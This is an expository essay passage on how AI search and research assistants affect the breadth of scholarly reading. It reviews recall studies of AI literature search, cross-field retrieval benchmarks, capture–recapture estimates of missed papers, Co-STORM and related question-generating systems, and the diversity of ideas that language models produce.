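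Gholami and colleagues also checked whether language models send people to a small set of websites. They measured concentration by squaring each website's share of visits and adding the squares, so 1 means all visits went to one site. In the five minutes after a query, the figure was 0.639 for language models and 0.644 for search engines among the same group of users. Over whole sessions, it was slightly higher for language models, at 0.634 compared with 0.630. Differences this small suggest that the two are about equal, although Gholami and colleagues write in places that language models disperse attention more widely.

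### Ten researchers and one new field

Most of these results describe what individuals read or write. They can't simply be added up to describe a group, because a group can become less varied while each of its members becomes more varied. Suppose ten researchers each read only their own field, and no two share a field. With an assistant's help, they all start following machine learning and spend half their reading time on it. Each researcher now reads two fields instead of one, but half of the group's reading is about machine learning.

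We can measure the group's variety with the sum of squared shares that Gholami and colleagues used. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the "effective number" of fields, which is the number of equally popular fields that would be just as varied. At first each field has a tenth of the group's reading, so the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and the effective number is 10. Afterwards machine learning has half and each of the ten others has a twentieth, so the sum is 0.5² + 10 × 0.05² = 0.275 and the effective number falls to 3.6.

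| | Fields per researcher | Fields that anyone reads | Effective number of fields for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| All add the same field | 2 | 11 | 3.6 |
| Each adds a different field | 2 | 20 | 20 |

In the middle row, whether reading has become broader depends on the measure. Each researcher reads more fields and the group reads one more field than before, but the group's attention is much more concentrated. The number of fields the group reads also falls if new reading displaces old. If each researcher had once followed their own field and an unusual neighbouring field that nobody else read, the group would have covered 20 fields. If they all dropped the neighbouring field for machine learning and statistics, each would follow three fields instead of two, but the group would cover only 12.

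*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a similar result in creative writing. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, readers rated stories written with AI as more creative, but the stories were also more alike. AI does not always reduce variety across a group, however. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) found that when people looked for news with AI search, the typical person's effective number of topics rose by about one and the whole group's by about two.

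The evidence for scientists is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that after 2022, publications in the major fields spread more evenly over about 3,000 topics, and scientists who left their main field moved to a wider range of other fields. This is the opposite of what happens in the example with ten researchers. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster, but those papers used AI as a research method. Neither study measured what a whole field reads, and a field's reading could converge for some years before its publications do.

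Each of the ten researchers benefits from knowing some machine learning, and no individual has a reason to stop learning it. But convergence hurts people who rely on others to know different things. The patient safety researcher's best chance of hearing about the ecologists' method without asking for it was a colleague who happened to read about insects. If that colleague now spends the time on machine learning, the patient safety researcher loses that chance, even though everyone in the department, including her, reads more widely than before.

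## How much of a literature AI search tools find

To measure a search tool's recall, the share of all relevant items it finds, researchers need a literature whose full extent they already know. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used the literature on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. Schultz had led a 2025 review of it, based on 102 articles from 1968 to 2023 that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Of these, 84 mention the plume only in passing and 18 discuss it substantially.

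In July and August 2026, they gave five AI tools the same prompt, which included the phrase and the four databases the human reviewers had searched. Three of the tools were online assistants in deep-research mode, which run many searches before writing a report. The other two were coding agents, which work on the user's computer and can operate a browser.

| Tool | Model | Articles found | Share of the 102 |
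|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (coding agent) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 41% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 39% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 16% |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 15% |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 7% |
| All five together | | 57 | 56% |

Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, so its true figure may be higher. Missing a passing mention also matters little to a reader. But even of the 18 substantial articles, each tool found only between 4 and 12.

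Conventional searches can do much better. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* reports that Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar together found 96% of the references in a set of reviews, but missed more than 5% in a third of the reviews. These figures somewhat overstate how much the searches find, because they count only references that a database search had found.

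### Why the tools missed articles

Much of the problem was access. Al Kalbani and colleagues reran the two coding agents with the same prompt after signing in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Signing in also got the agents past some websites that had blocked them as bots, so the test doesn't show how much of the increase came from the subscriptions themselves.

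Website blocking caused one agent to miss even free articles. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests, and the agent found none of the society's 11 articles in the set. Codex could access the site and found eight. Google Scholar's limits on automated use interrupted both agents.

Some articles were hard to find even with access, because the tools could not search their text. Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for "Spanish plume". Google Scholar returned 183 because it also searches full texts. The magazine *Weather* published 35 of the 102 articles, but its issues before about 2005 are online only as scanned images. The five tools together found two of its 11 articles from that period. Overall, they found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but 48% of those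 from 1995 to 2019.

These results come from one topic and one run of each tool. Newer models may do better, but they still can't read articles behind a paywall, and their users may not realise that those articles exist. The test was also easy in one respect, because the prompt supplied the exact phrase to look for, while the patient safety researcher does not know to search for "species richness".

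### What the tools made of the articles

To test reading separately from searching, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents its user uploads. All three correctly identified the 18 substantial articles, but they classed 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial too. A newcomer relying on any one of them would have had 52 to 84 articles to read instead of 18.

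Each tool then wrote a synthesis of the literature on ten set themes. Schultz and a second storm expert, Alexandra Anderson-Frey, rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. Both gave higher marks for accuracy than for insight. Anderson-Frey rated accuracy at 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 and insight at 2.3 to 2.5, and described the texts as "fine, but quite uninsightful". Schultz gave higher ratings, including 4.2 for insight to Claude Code.

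Nobody rated the human review on the same scale, so it can only be compared with the AI syntheses on content. One of the review's main points is that later authors misapplied the term to humid air near the ground, when it originally meant a warm, dry layer above. One synthesis repeated that mistake. All three overstated how far the literature agrees, although the tools had been told not to call anything a consensus without evidence. None recognised that air travelling from Africa passes over Spain, which is central to the debate about where the plume comes from. Codex and Claude Code did propose future research similar to the review's suggestions. The prompt may partly explain the lack of insight, because it penalised unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation. It also named several problems that the human reviewers had to discover themselves.

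### Searching from an unsolved problem

Researchers with an unsolved problem often can't name what they are looking for. *INSPIRE* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search on 476 computer science problems, each taken from a paper that solved it. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to write a brief of about 180 words describing the problem as it stood before the solution. Its instructions were to leave out the paper's name, method and results.

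Search agents received only the brief and could search only papers posted more than three months before the solution. Each agent submitted up to ten papers as worth reading. Ding and colleagues checked these against earlier work that the solution cited. Other models had graded that work by how much the solution relied on it.

Some briefs partly revealed the solution. Ding and colleagues had a model try to guess the target paper from each brief, and set aside the briefs where it guessed confidently. In one example, the model could not name the paper but inferred which kind of neural network the paper probably used. Some of the solutions may also have been in the agents' training data.

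Even so, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, found 21.5% of the graded papers on average. It found at least one for 72.3% of the problems, at least three for 32.1% and at least five for 6.7%, with each percentage counting only the problems that had at least that many to find. Its overall score was 0.284, on a scale where 1 means listing the best papers in the ideal order.

Most of the loss occurred during the search, before the agent chose which papers to submit. If Claude Opus 5 had selected and ordered the papers in its search results perfectly, it would have scored 0.480. Leaving out useful papers it had seen lowered the score by a further 0.094, and putting the submitted papers in the wrong order lowered it by 0.102. Searching more did not necessarily help. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 34.7 searches and other tool calls per problem, compared with 21.1 for Claude Opus 5, but scored 0.151.

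These scores measure how well agents recover one team's sources, so a helpful paper that the team didn't cite counts as a wrong answer. The grading also excluded papers more than four years older than the solution, so a classic like Chao's would not have counted.

For 207 computer science papers, *ScholarCatalyst* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by asking the lead authors to judge which earlier papers had helped their project or could have helped. Given the project's original questions, the best embedding search placed 48% of these earlier papers in its top 20 results. An agent that could run its own searches found 42% with an older model, GPT-4.1, and about half with Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data may have included the finished papers.

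Kim and colleagues conclude that agents do no better than embedding search, but the comparison favours the embedding model because it helped choose which uncited papers the researchers judged. On the projects' central questions, where nearly all the helpful papers came from the researchers' own reference lists, Claude Fable 5.1 found just over half of them and the best embedding search found 39%.

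Their other tests suggest that the main difficulty is knowing what to search for. When they gave an agent the finished paper's title and abstract, its recall on the central questions rose from 39% to 50%. Letting an agent read more than the abstracts of the papers it found made little difference.

### Was work from other fields harder to find?

Ding and colleagues took all their problems from computer science and did not compare helpful papers from the same field with those from other fields. In Kim and colleagues' study, 49.5% of the helpful papers came from outside the project's subject area. But nearly all the searchable papers were in computer science, so most of those outside papers presumably came from other branches of it.

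*Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested distant connections directly, with 1,300 queries from 26 fields. The test used citations in which a paper had borrowed an idea from a different topic. For example, the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, a way for a computer to learn to generate data, drew on a physics paper about moving a system from one equilibrium to another. Each query described only the borrower's problem. A search tool had to rank 151 candidates, including the useful paper and 150 others that looked relevant but did not help.

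A random order would put the useful paper from another field in the top ten 7% of the time. The best of eleven existing search tools did so 26% of the time, and two built for scientific papers did so only 9% and 12% of the time. A language model that compared the same candidates put the paper in the top ten 81% of the time. So a model can often recognise a useful paper from another field when given it, but ordinary search tools rarely rank the paper high enough to reach the model.

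Jung and colleagues included no same-topic answers for comparison, so their test does not measure how much harder such papers are to find than papers from the same field. They made the test hard on purpose by choosing most of the 150 distractors from papers that other search tools had ranked highly. But it was easier than real research in one way, because the useful paper was always among the candidates.

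Kulikowski (2026), in *Same Problem, Different Field*, suggests that scientific search tools perform poorly because many of them learn which papers are similar from citations, and so group papers by field. On a small set of papers from different fields that solve the same computational problem, one such tool, SPECTER, scored 0.095 when it compared abstracts, while a simple method based on shared words scored 0.222. SPECTER's score rose to 0.334 when it compared descriptions of each paper's problem and method written without field-specific vocabulary.

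Rewriting the query may help too, though the evidence conflicts. Jung and colleagues had a language model write a hypothetical text answering each query, then searched for papers that shared words with it. This raised recall from 16% to 44%. Recall fell sharply when Kim and colleagues searched with hypothetical abstracts, but they used an older model to write the abstracts and embeddings to find matching papers.

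### Different engines, different sources

If one tool misses a paper, a second may find it. In December 2025, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*) sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. For each pair of systems, they measured overlap by dividing the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources the two returned between them. Overlap averaged 18% for ordinary search and AI Overviews, 16% for ordinary search and Gemini, and 11% for AI Overviews and Gemini. Each system returned about nine sources, so an overlap of 18% means that roughly three were the same.

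Some of this difference is random. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice on the same system, the overlap between runs was 78% for ordinary search, 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini. Asking Gemini the same question again is therefore an easy way to see a few new sources.

Other differences were systematic. The AI systems relied less on popular websites and on government and educational institutions. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers that ordinary search and AI Overviews often returned, including Nature, Wiley and ScienceDirect. All 21 had blocked a Google crawler, and Gemini can cite only sites that allow it. A researcher could easily mistake the lack of *Nature* papers in an answer for a judgement about their relevance.

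AI search tools can use different sources from ordinary search without finding different ideas. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* that 53% of the websites AI Overviews used were outside Google's top ten results for the same query. But the five AI systems they tested covered between 71% and 78% of the relevant concepts on average, compared with 78% for Google's top ten. On the queries where the systems agreed least, many of which were vague or ambiguous, ordinary search covered a median of 67%, compared with 55% for AI Overviews. A list of separate results can cover several meanings of a vague question, which may help someone who doesn't yet know the right search terms.

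### Estimating what two searches missed

For most subjects, nobody has a complete list like the one for the Spanish plume. Capture–recapture, another method from ecology, estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch carry marks. Spoor, Airey and colleagues applied the same reasoning to papers in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches* (1996).

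Suppose one search finds 60 relevant papers and another finds 50, with 40 in common. The second search found 40 of the first search's 60, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the relevant papers, its 50 papers are two-thirds of the total, so the total is 75. In general, the estimated total is the two counts multiplied together and divided by the overlap, here 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. The searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 distinct papers, so about 5 seem to be missing.

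Spoor and colleagues compared a MEDLINE search for clinical trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine* with a hand search of the journal. They estimated that there were 160 trials in total and that both searches had missed two of them, with a margin of error from zero to six. The two methods tended to miss trials for different reasons. Hand searchers overlooked some, while the MEDLINE search missed trials with poor indexing or abstracts that did not describe the study design.

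The method assumes that a paper found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. If both searches tend to miss the same papers, they overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate is too low. Suppose the true total in the first example is 102, but 27 of those papers exist only as scanned images that neither tool can search. Independent searches of the same size would have had about 29 papers in common, not 40. The estimate of 75 would be correct for the papers the tools could search, but the searches would have missed 32 papers in all, not 5.

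The usual margin of error does not show this, because it allows for chance but not for papers that neither search could find. In the example, Spoor and colleagues' formula for small samples gives a 95% range of about 69 to 81, far below 102.

In the Spanish plume results, for example, capture–recapture would have underestimated the total number of articles. Codex found 42 and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, both using GPT-5.6 Sol. All five tools together found 57, so these two must have shared at least 25. Capture–recapture would therefore have estimated at most 67 articles (42 × 40 / 25), but there were 102.

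More elaborate models can allow for some dependence between searches, but their estimates vary. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes work by Rücker and colleagues in which two models gave estimates of 82 and 127 for the number of articles a review had missed. Estimates are also less certain when the numbers are small. Lane, Dykeman and Ferri estimated that their search for a review in critical care medicine had found 38 of 48 eligible articles, or 79%, but the total could plausibly have been from 39 to 131, making the share found between 29% and 97%.

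A second search should therefore use a different method, not just a different tool. Switching tools can change the results a great deal. Grossman and colleagues found that Google's and Bing's ordinary results had even less in common than Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews. But when thousands of pages are relevant, two search engines can show different ones and still miss the same paper, because neither has access to it or because it doesn't use the words in the query. Searching full texts after abstracts can find papers that use those words only in the body, and logging in to a library after searching the open web can find papers that aren't freely available.

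Capture–recapture can help the patient safety researcher judge whether she has finished searching a field, but not whether she has chosen the right fields. Suppose she asks two assistants about under-reporting, and each returns 30 relevant papers, 29 of them the same. The estimated total is 31, which is how many she has. That may be right for papers on under-reporting, but neither search covered ecology. Following citations from those papers would also miss ecology if nobody has linked the fields, as with Swanson's two literatures. If her second search did cover ecology, it might share no papers with the first, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

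## Co-STORM: a system that asks questions for the reader

Every search in those tests began with a prompt, query or brief that somebody had written for the tool. Co-STORM supplies some of the questions itself. Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2024) describe the system in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, which borrows Kirzner's distinction between search and discovery. They modelled it on the way children learn by listening to adults talk and sometimes joining in. The user watches several simulated speakers discuss a topic and can interrupt at any time.

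### The predecessor, STORM

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang et al., 2024) presents STORM, a system that writes Wikipedia-style articles. The paper reports that a model told to ask questions about a topic produces mostly what, when and where questions, but produces better ones when told to take a particular perspective. For example, an event planner would ask about transport and the budget for the opening ceremony of the 2022 Winter Olympics.

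STORM finds perspectives by having a model list related topics, reading the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles, and proposing five kinds of contributor, plus one who covers the basic facts. Each contributor then interviews a simulated expert for up to five rounds, and the expert's answers come from web searches.

Shao and colleagues tested what each part of the system added while keeping the number of questions the same. The full system collected about 100 different sources per topic, compared with 54 without the perspectives and 40 when the model generated all its questions at once instead of basing each one on earlier answers. But the extra sources did not always change the article's outline much. When GPT-4 wrote the outlines, their headings matched those of the human-written article almost as well without the perspectives (92.4%) as with them (92.7%).

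Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared STORM's articles with those of a simpler system that searched for the topic and then for each section heading. They preferred STORM's in 26 of 40 comparisons. When they preferred the other article, they often found STORM's less verifiable because it contained connections between facts that its sources did not support. This is a particular danger for anyone looking for links between fields, because a wide search collects many unrelated facts and a reader can mistake an invented connection between two of them for a discovery.

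### How a Co-STORM discussion works

STORM's user types in a topic and receives an article. Co-STORM turns the research into a conversation:

1. The system searches for background on the topic, and a model proposes three experts. For AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, it suggested an AI expert, a geneticist and a molecular biologist.
2. Each expert speaks once, and then they take turns. At each turn the model decides whether the expert should ask a new question, ask for more information, answer a question or add to an answer. To answer, it writes a search query, reads the results and replies with citations.
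3. After two turns in a row that answer or add detail, a moderator asks a question based on pages that the experts' searches returned but nobody cited. The system then picks new experts to suit the question.
4. Meanwhile, a mind map sorts the information under headings and subheadings. When a heading has more than ten items, the system divides it.
5. If the user says something, the system searches for it, updates the experts and continues from there. Otherwise the discussion carries on by itself. At the end, the user can ask for a report based on the mind map.

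Jiang and colleagues added the moderator because experts left to themselves kept adding details to the same few points.

The Co-STORM paper includes a full discussion of AlphaFold 3. After the experts have covered drug discovery, the moderator asks about combining AlphaFold 3 with self-driving laboratories, in which robots and machine learning run experiments automatically. The user had not mentioned these laboratories. Someone who worked on drugs might have welcomed the suggestion, but this user next asked whether AlphaFold 3 would affect the stock market.

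One speaker in the same discussion credits AlphaFold 3 with almost 99% accuracy for human proteins, which looks like a mistake. Another speaker cites one of the same sources for AlphaFold 3's "near-complete prediction of human protein structures", so the figure was probably the share of proteins with a prediction, not the accuracy of the predictions. A newcomer to the field could easily miss this.

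### How the moderator ranks unused pages

The experts' searches return more pages than the experts cite. The moderator ranks the pages left over since its last turn with this formula:

score = (similarity to the topic)^a × (1 − similarity to the question that retrieved it)^(1 − a)

Both are cosine similarities between embeddings. Jiang and colleagues set a to 0.5, which makes the score the square root of the product of its two parts. A page scores well if it is about the topic but does not answer the question it was retrieved for.

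Suppose the patient safety researcher's topic is medication errors, and an expert has asked why nurses don't report them. The table shows three unused pages with invented similarities.

| Unused page | Similarity to topic | Similarity to question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another article on why nurses don't report errors | 0.8 | 0.9 | √(0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28 |
| An article on errors that pharmacy software catches | 0.6 | 0.3 | √(0.6 × 0.7) ≈ 0.65 |
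| The ecologists' paper on unseen species | 0.2 | 0.1 | √(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.42 |

The first page is the closest to her topic, but it ranks last because it would mostly repeat what the experts have already covered. The second page ranks first and would give the discussion a new direction. The ecologists' paper ranks above the first page, which it would not do in an ordinary ranking by similarity to the topic, but below the second because it is about traps and beetles and shares hardly any words with her topic. The moderator bases its question on the ranked pages together, so the paper might still influence the question if there were only three pages, but probably not if there were dozens like the second.

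A lower value of a would give less weight to the topic, and below about 0.19 the ecologists' paper would come first. But a page of advice for beetle collectors might have the same two similarities, and it would then rise just as far. The formula can favour unfamiliar material, but it doesn't measure whether that material is useful. A language model that reads the candidates might do better, since one picked out useful papers from other fields well in Jung and colleagues' test.

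The paper might also never reach the moderator, which can rank only what the experts' searches have returned. A search about nurses and reporting would rarely return a page with a similarity of 0.1 to the question. The searches are more likely to find the paper if one of the experts is a statistician who asks how many kinds of error the reports have missed. Whether the system includes a statistician depends on the background information it finds about medication errors, which comes from the researcher's own field.

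### Tests with a simulated user

For the automatic tests, Jiang and colleagues used 100 topics and goals that people had entered on the public STORM website. GPT-4o both ran Co-STORM and simulated the user. The researchers compared Co-STORM with a chatbot that searched the web and answered one question at a time, and with a version of STORM that wrote a report and then answered questions. Each session ended after 30 searches. A smaller model, Prometheus 2, scored the final reports from 1 to 5.

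| System | Breadth | Depth | Novelty | Pages cited per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with search | 3.50 | 3.26 | 2.44 | 2.9 |
| STORM with questions afterwards | 3.61 | 3.43 | 2.50 | 2.9 |
| Co-STORM | 3.79 | 3.77 | 3.05 | 6.0 |
| Co-STORM with only one expert | 3.75 | 3.77 | 2.93 | 5.9 |
| Co-STORM without the moderator | 3.69 | 3.41 | 2.89 | 5.7 |

Co-STORM's lead in depth and novelty over the first two systems was statistically significant, but its lead in breadth was not. Jiang and colleagues report no significance tests for the last two rows.

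The paper calls the moderator an important part of the design, and removing it did more harm than removing two of the three experts. But the moderator explains only about a quarter of the gain in novelty. Co-STORM scored 0.61 points higher than the chatbot on novelty, and removing the moderator reduced that lead by 0.16. Removing it also reduced the 0.51-point lead in depth by 0.36, or about 70%. This is surprising because the moderator's job is to change the subject. Perhaps most of the novelty came from having agents that ask questions, regardless of which agent asks them.

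Co-STORM also cited twice as many pages per answer as the chatbot, but the material it collected was only slightly more varied. Jiang and colleagues measured variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the pieces of information each system gathered. Co-STORM scored 0.602 and the chatbot 0.595.

The novelty score is doubtful. Prometheus 2 was told to reward reports for covering aspects that relate to the user's goal but do not follow directly from it. It had no information about what a real reader already knew, so it could not identify anyone's unknown unknowns. Jiang and colleagues also had two people grade the novelty of ten questions from the discussions. The correlation with the model's grades was 0.32, which chance alone could easily produce with ten items. They did not check the scores for whole reports against human grades.

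### Twenty people try it

Jiang and colleagues then recruited 20 volunteers online. Half compared Co-STORM with Google Search, and the other half compared it with the chatbot. Each person researched two similar topics, one with each system, and the order varied. The tasks included finding an original angle for an article about AlphaFold 3, preparing a one-hour talk on language models and copyright, and reviewing the literature on a concept in sociology. The study took each person 45 to 60 minutes. One person in the chatbot group left no record of using the system, so that group's results cover nine people.

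| Average rating out of 5 | Google Search | Co-STORM (same 10 people) | Chatbot | Co-STORM (same 9 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Breadth | 3.60 | 4.10 | 3.11 | 4.22 |
| Depth | 3.10 | 4.00 | 3.11 | 4.00 |
| Serendipity | 2.70 | 3.90 | 2.78 | 3.78 |

The questionnaire described serendipity as covering "novel aspects that I haven't thought about". Serendipity showed the largest gap between Co-STORM and Google, and one of the two largest between Co-STORM and the chatbot. The serendipity gap was statistically significant in both comparisons. The only other significant gap was in breadth, between Co-STORM and the chatbot.

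Overall, seven of ten people (70%) preferred Co-STORM to Google, and seven of nine (78%) preferred it to the chatbot. With so few people, the true shares could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93% and from 40% to 97%, respectively. Participants chose to rate about a third of the individual turns in the discussion, and judged that 89% of those turns steered it in a new and interesting direction. But four of the 19 said the chatbot was better at following instructions when they had a clear target.

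This is decent evidence that people enjoy being shown things they had not thought of, and that Co-STORM shows them more of these than a chatbot that waits for questions. The study did not test whether people found anything important that they would otherwise have missed. It had no list of what was worth finding on each topic, and did not measure what people learned. Jiang and colleagues also chose the topics. Someone who has never read about AlphaFold 3 will find nearly everything about it new, including plenty they could have read in an ordinary article. It is much harder to find something both new and useful to a researcher who knows her own field well.

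New directions can also be trivial. In another discussion, which Jiang and colleagues present as a success for the moderator, the moderator asks how combining "digital twins" (detailed simulations of real systems) with AI and quantum computing could speed up the development of artificial superintelligence. Few people would have thought of that question, but it may not have been worth asking.

### A rival team repeats the test

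Xi, Yin and colleagues (2025) reran Co-STORM on the same 100 topics, with the same scoring model, to compare it with their own system, *OmniThink*. OmniThink searches for the topic, divides the results into subtopics, and uses a summary of what it has found to decide where to search next. It does not simulate experts. Xi and colleagues removed the user from Co-STORM, so they tested only the part that runs by itself. The table shows the novelty scores.

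| Language model | Plain search and summary | Co-STORM without a user | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.22 | 3.89 | 4.31 |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.21 | 2.73 | 3.38 |
| o1-preview | 3.44 | 2.97 | 3.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.44 | 4.47 | 4.59 |

Co-STORM clearly beat plain search with only one of the four models, lost with two, and roughly tied with DeepSeek-R1. Xi and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and the user may be essential to how Co-STORM works. Still, these results make it hard to argue that simulated discussions reliably produce more novel reports.

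With GPT-4o, the pages behind the plain summaries were nearly all alike, with a variety of 0.10 compared with 0.63 for Co-STORM. Yet Prometheus 2 judged the plain summaries more novel. This is another reason to distrust the score, which does not seem to reward a wide range of sources.

These models are all old now. A stronger model might need less help from simulated experts to ask good questions, or might simulate them much better. Researchers still use STORM as a point of comparison, for example in *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of systems that write research summaries.

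### Systems that start from a list of disciplines

Co-STORM chooses its experts from what it reads about the topic, whereas *DiscipLink* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of academic disciplines. GPT-4 picks the disciplines that could be relevant to a project, chooses subfields within them, and writes questions as an expert in each subfield would. The questions are in plain language so that an outsider can judge them. When the user selects one, the system drafts possible answers, extracts the field's technical terms from them, and searches for those terms. The drafts may contain mistakes, but the system uses them only as a source of search terms.

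This comes closer to what the patient safety researcher needs. If DiscipLink showed her a question like "How can you estimate how many kinds you have not yet seen?", she could see that it was relevant without knowing the term "species richness". But GPT-4 would first have to identify ecology as a field that could be relevant to medication errors.

DiscipLink also has a different way of favouring unfamiliar material. When a user looks at the papers that a given paper cites or is cited by, the system ranks their disciplines by adding each discipline's average similarity to the topic to 1 / (U + 1). U is the number of papers the user has collected from that discipline plus the number of questions they have searched in it. If nursing has a similarity of 0.6 and U is 4, it scores 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If ecology has a similarity of 0.2 and U is 0, it scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 and comes first. Because the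 formula adds the two numbers instead of multiplying them, unfamiliar vocabulary counts against a discipline much less than in Co-STORM. But the ranking covers only papers linked by citations, so it would not help if nobody had connected the two fields.

Twelve postgraduate students each spent 30 minutes on an assigned topic with DiscipLink and 30 minutes on another with their usual tools. They rated how well they had found relevant literature they had not planned to look for, and the average was 6.08 out of 7 with DiscipLink and 4.67 without it, a difference of borderline significance. They did not find significantly more papers with DiscipLink. Two experienced researchers, who did not know which tool each student had used, rated the outlines produced with DiscipLink as more comprehensive (6.63 compared with 5.83 out of 10). These ratings are better evidence than the Co-STORM study offers,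 because the judges were not the users. Some students complained that there were too many questions to sort through.

### Letting the user choose the experts

Some of Co-STORM's users wanted more control over the experts. *PersonaFlow* (2024) lets researchers edit the profiles of simulated experts from different disciplines. *Perspectra* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) puts its experts in an online forum, where a user can tag the ones they want to hear from, start separate threads, and see which expert supports or attacks which claim.

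Eighteen students and researchers used Perspectra for one research proposal and an ordinary group chat with simulated experts for another. They revised their proposals more often with Perspectra (5.35 times on average, compared with 2.19). In GPT-5's ratings, the proposals written with Perspectra improved more in clarity and feasibility, though not significantly more overall. A biologist welcomed the outside views because "we never think about ethics, laws, or anything like economics".

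When users tagged an expert, 58% of their replies crossed disciplines, compared with 41% when they did not. There were only 51 replies, and the percentages imply counts of 7 out of 12 and 16 out of 39. The group chat also had simulated experts, so the study shows the benefit of a better interface, not of having experts. Users also need some idea of whom to ask. The patient safety researcher would have no reason to tag an ecologist, even if she saw one in the list.

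### Do current research agents work this way?

Parts of the approach are now common. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes BioMedSearch, which splits a biomedical question into smaller ones and searches several databases at once. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes agents that propose research ideas and revise them in response to simulated reviewers. These reviewers resemble Co-STORM's experts, but they respond to an existing idea. Other systems let users redirect a long search while it is running. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) tested this with 15 frequent users of deep-research tools, and *Interaction as Intelligence* (2025) tested it with 13 graduate students, who brought their own problems and put the same questions to tools from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

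The moderator's method of looking for pages that do not answer the question seems to be much rarer. BioMedSearch does almost the reverse. It drops results that contain too few of the expected keywords and ranks the rest by similarity, so it would probably drop the ecologists' paper at the first step. Kim and colleagues point out that even agents that keep rewriting their queries see only the top results of each search. Commercial assistants may do something like the moderator's job, but it is hard to tell from the outside.

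*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that developers have focused much more on agents that answer questions than on agents that come up with good questions. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) treats questions about unknown unknowns as a direction for future agents, and recommends that agents offer them only as invitations to explore, because neither the user nor the system yet has evidence that they are worth pursuing. By that standard, it was reasonable for the moderator to ask about self-driving laboratories and for the user to ignore the question.

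## Asking an assistant what has been overlooked

A researcher can hear about things they have not considered without a special system like Co-STORM, by describing their project to an ordinary assistant and asking "What am I missing?" Asking takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of the answer. If the patient safety researcher had asked this about her 400 reports, she would have solved the first of her four problems, which was having no question.

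The other three would remain. She would describe her project in terms of hospitals and nurses, and the assistant would probably list what people who write about hospitals and nurses usually mention, such as workload and fear of blame. Such a list can catch real mistakes, but mostly ones that a colleague in her field would also have caught. No experiment seems to have tested this with researchers. The closest evidence comes from studies of how varied models' ideas are and of assistants that make suggestions unprompted.

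### Why the suggestions resemble one another

The Mack Institute's *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* describes an experiment in which people invented toys using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94% of ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas of people who didn't use ChatGPT were all different.

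In *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and each of 99 separate sessions with a language model. They classified every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 of these and the model's covered 89.

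One possible cause is that people in a group know different things, so they start from different points. A model has learned from the writing of a vast number of people, but every session draws on the same mixture of that writing and tends to start from the same point. The other possible cause is fixation, in which early ideas shape later ones. If a model's first idea is a device that tracks progress, that idea becomes part of the text it continues from, and more tracking devices are likely to follow.

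To separate the two causes, Deng and colleagues first looked only at opening ideas. Each idea belonged to three of 28 categories, one for each way of classifying it. The opening ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, and those of ten model sessions covered 8.7. They then measured how quickly each person or session reached new categories over ten ideas. The rates were almost identical, at about 1.02 new categories per idea. The model was therefore no more fixated than people were, and the difference arose because its sessions began with more similar ideas.

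When they repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the opening ideas of ten sessions covered only 4.2 categories. The minimum is three, which would mean that all ten sessions opened with the same type of idea. Asking again in a fresh session may therefore add little. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, report that newer models produce more diverse ideas than older ones, though still less diverse than people's. They studied different products and compared more models, so it is unclear whether the problem is getting better or worse.

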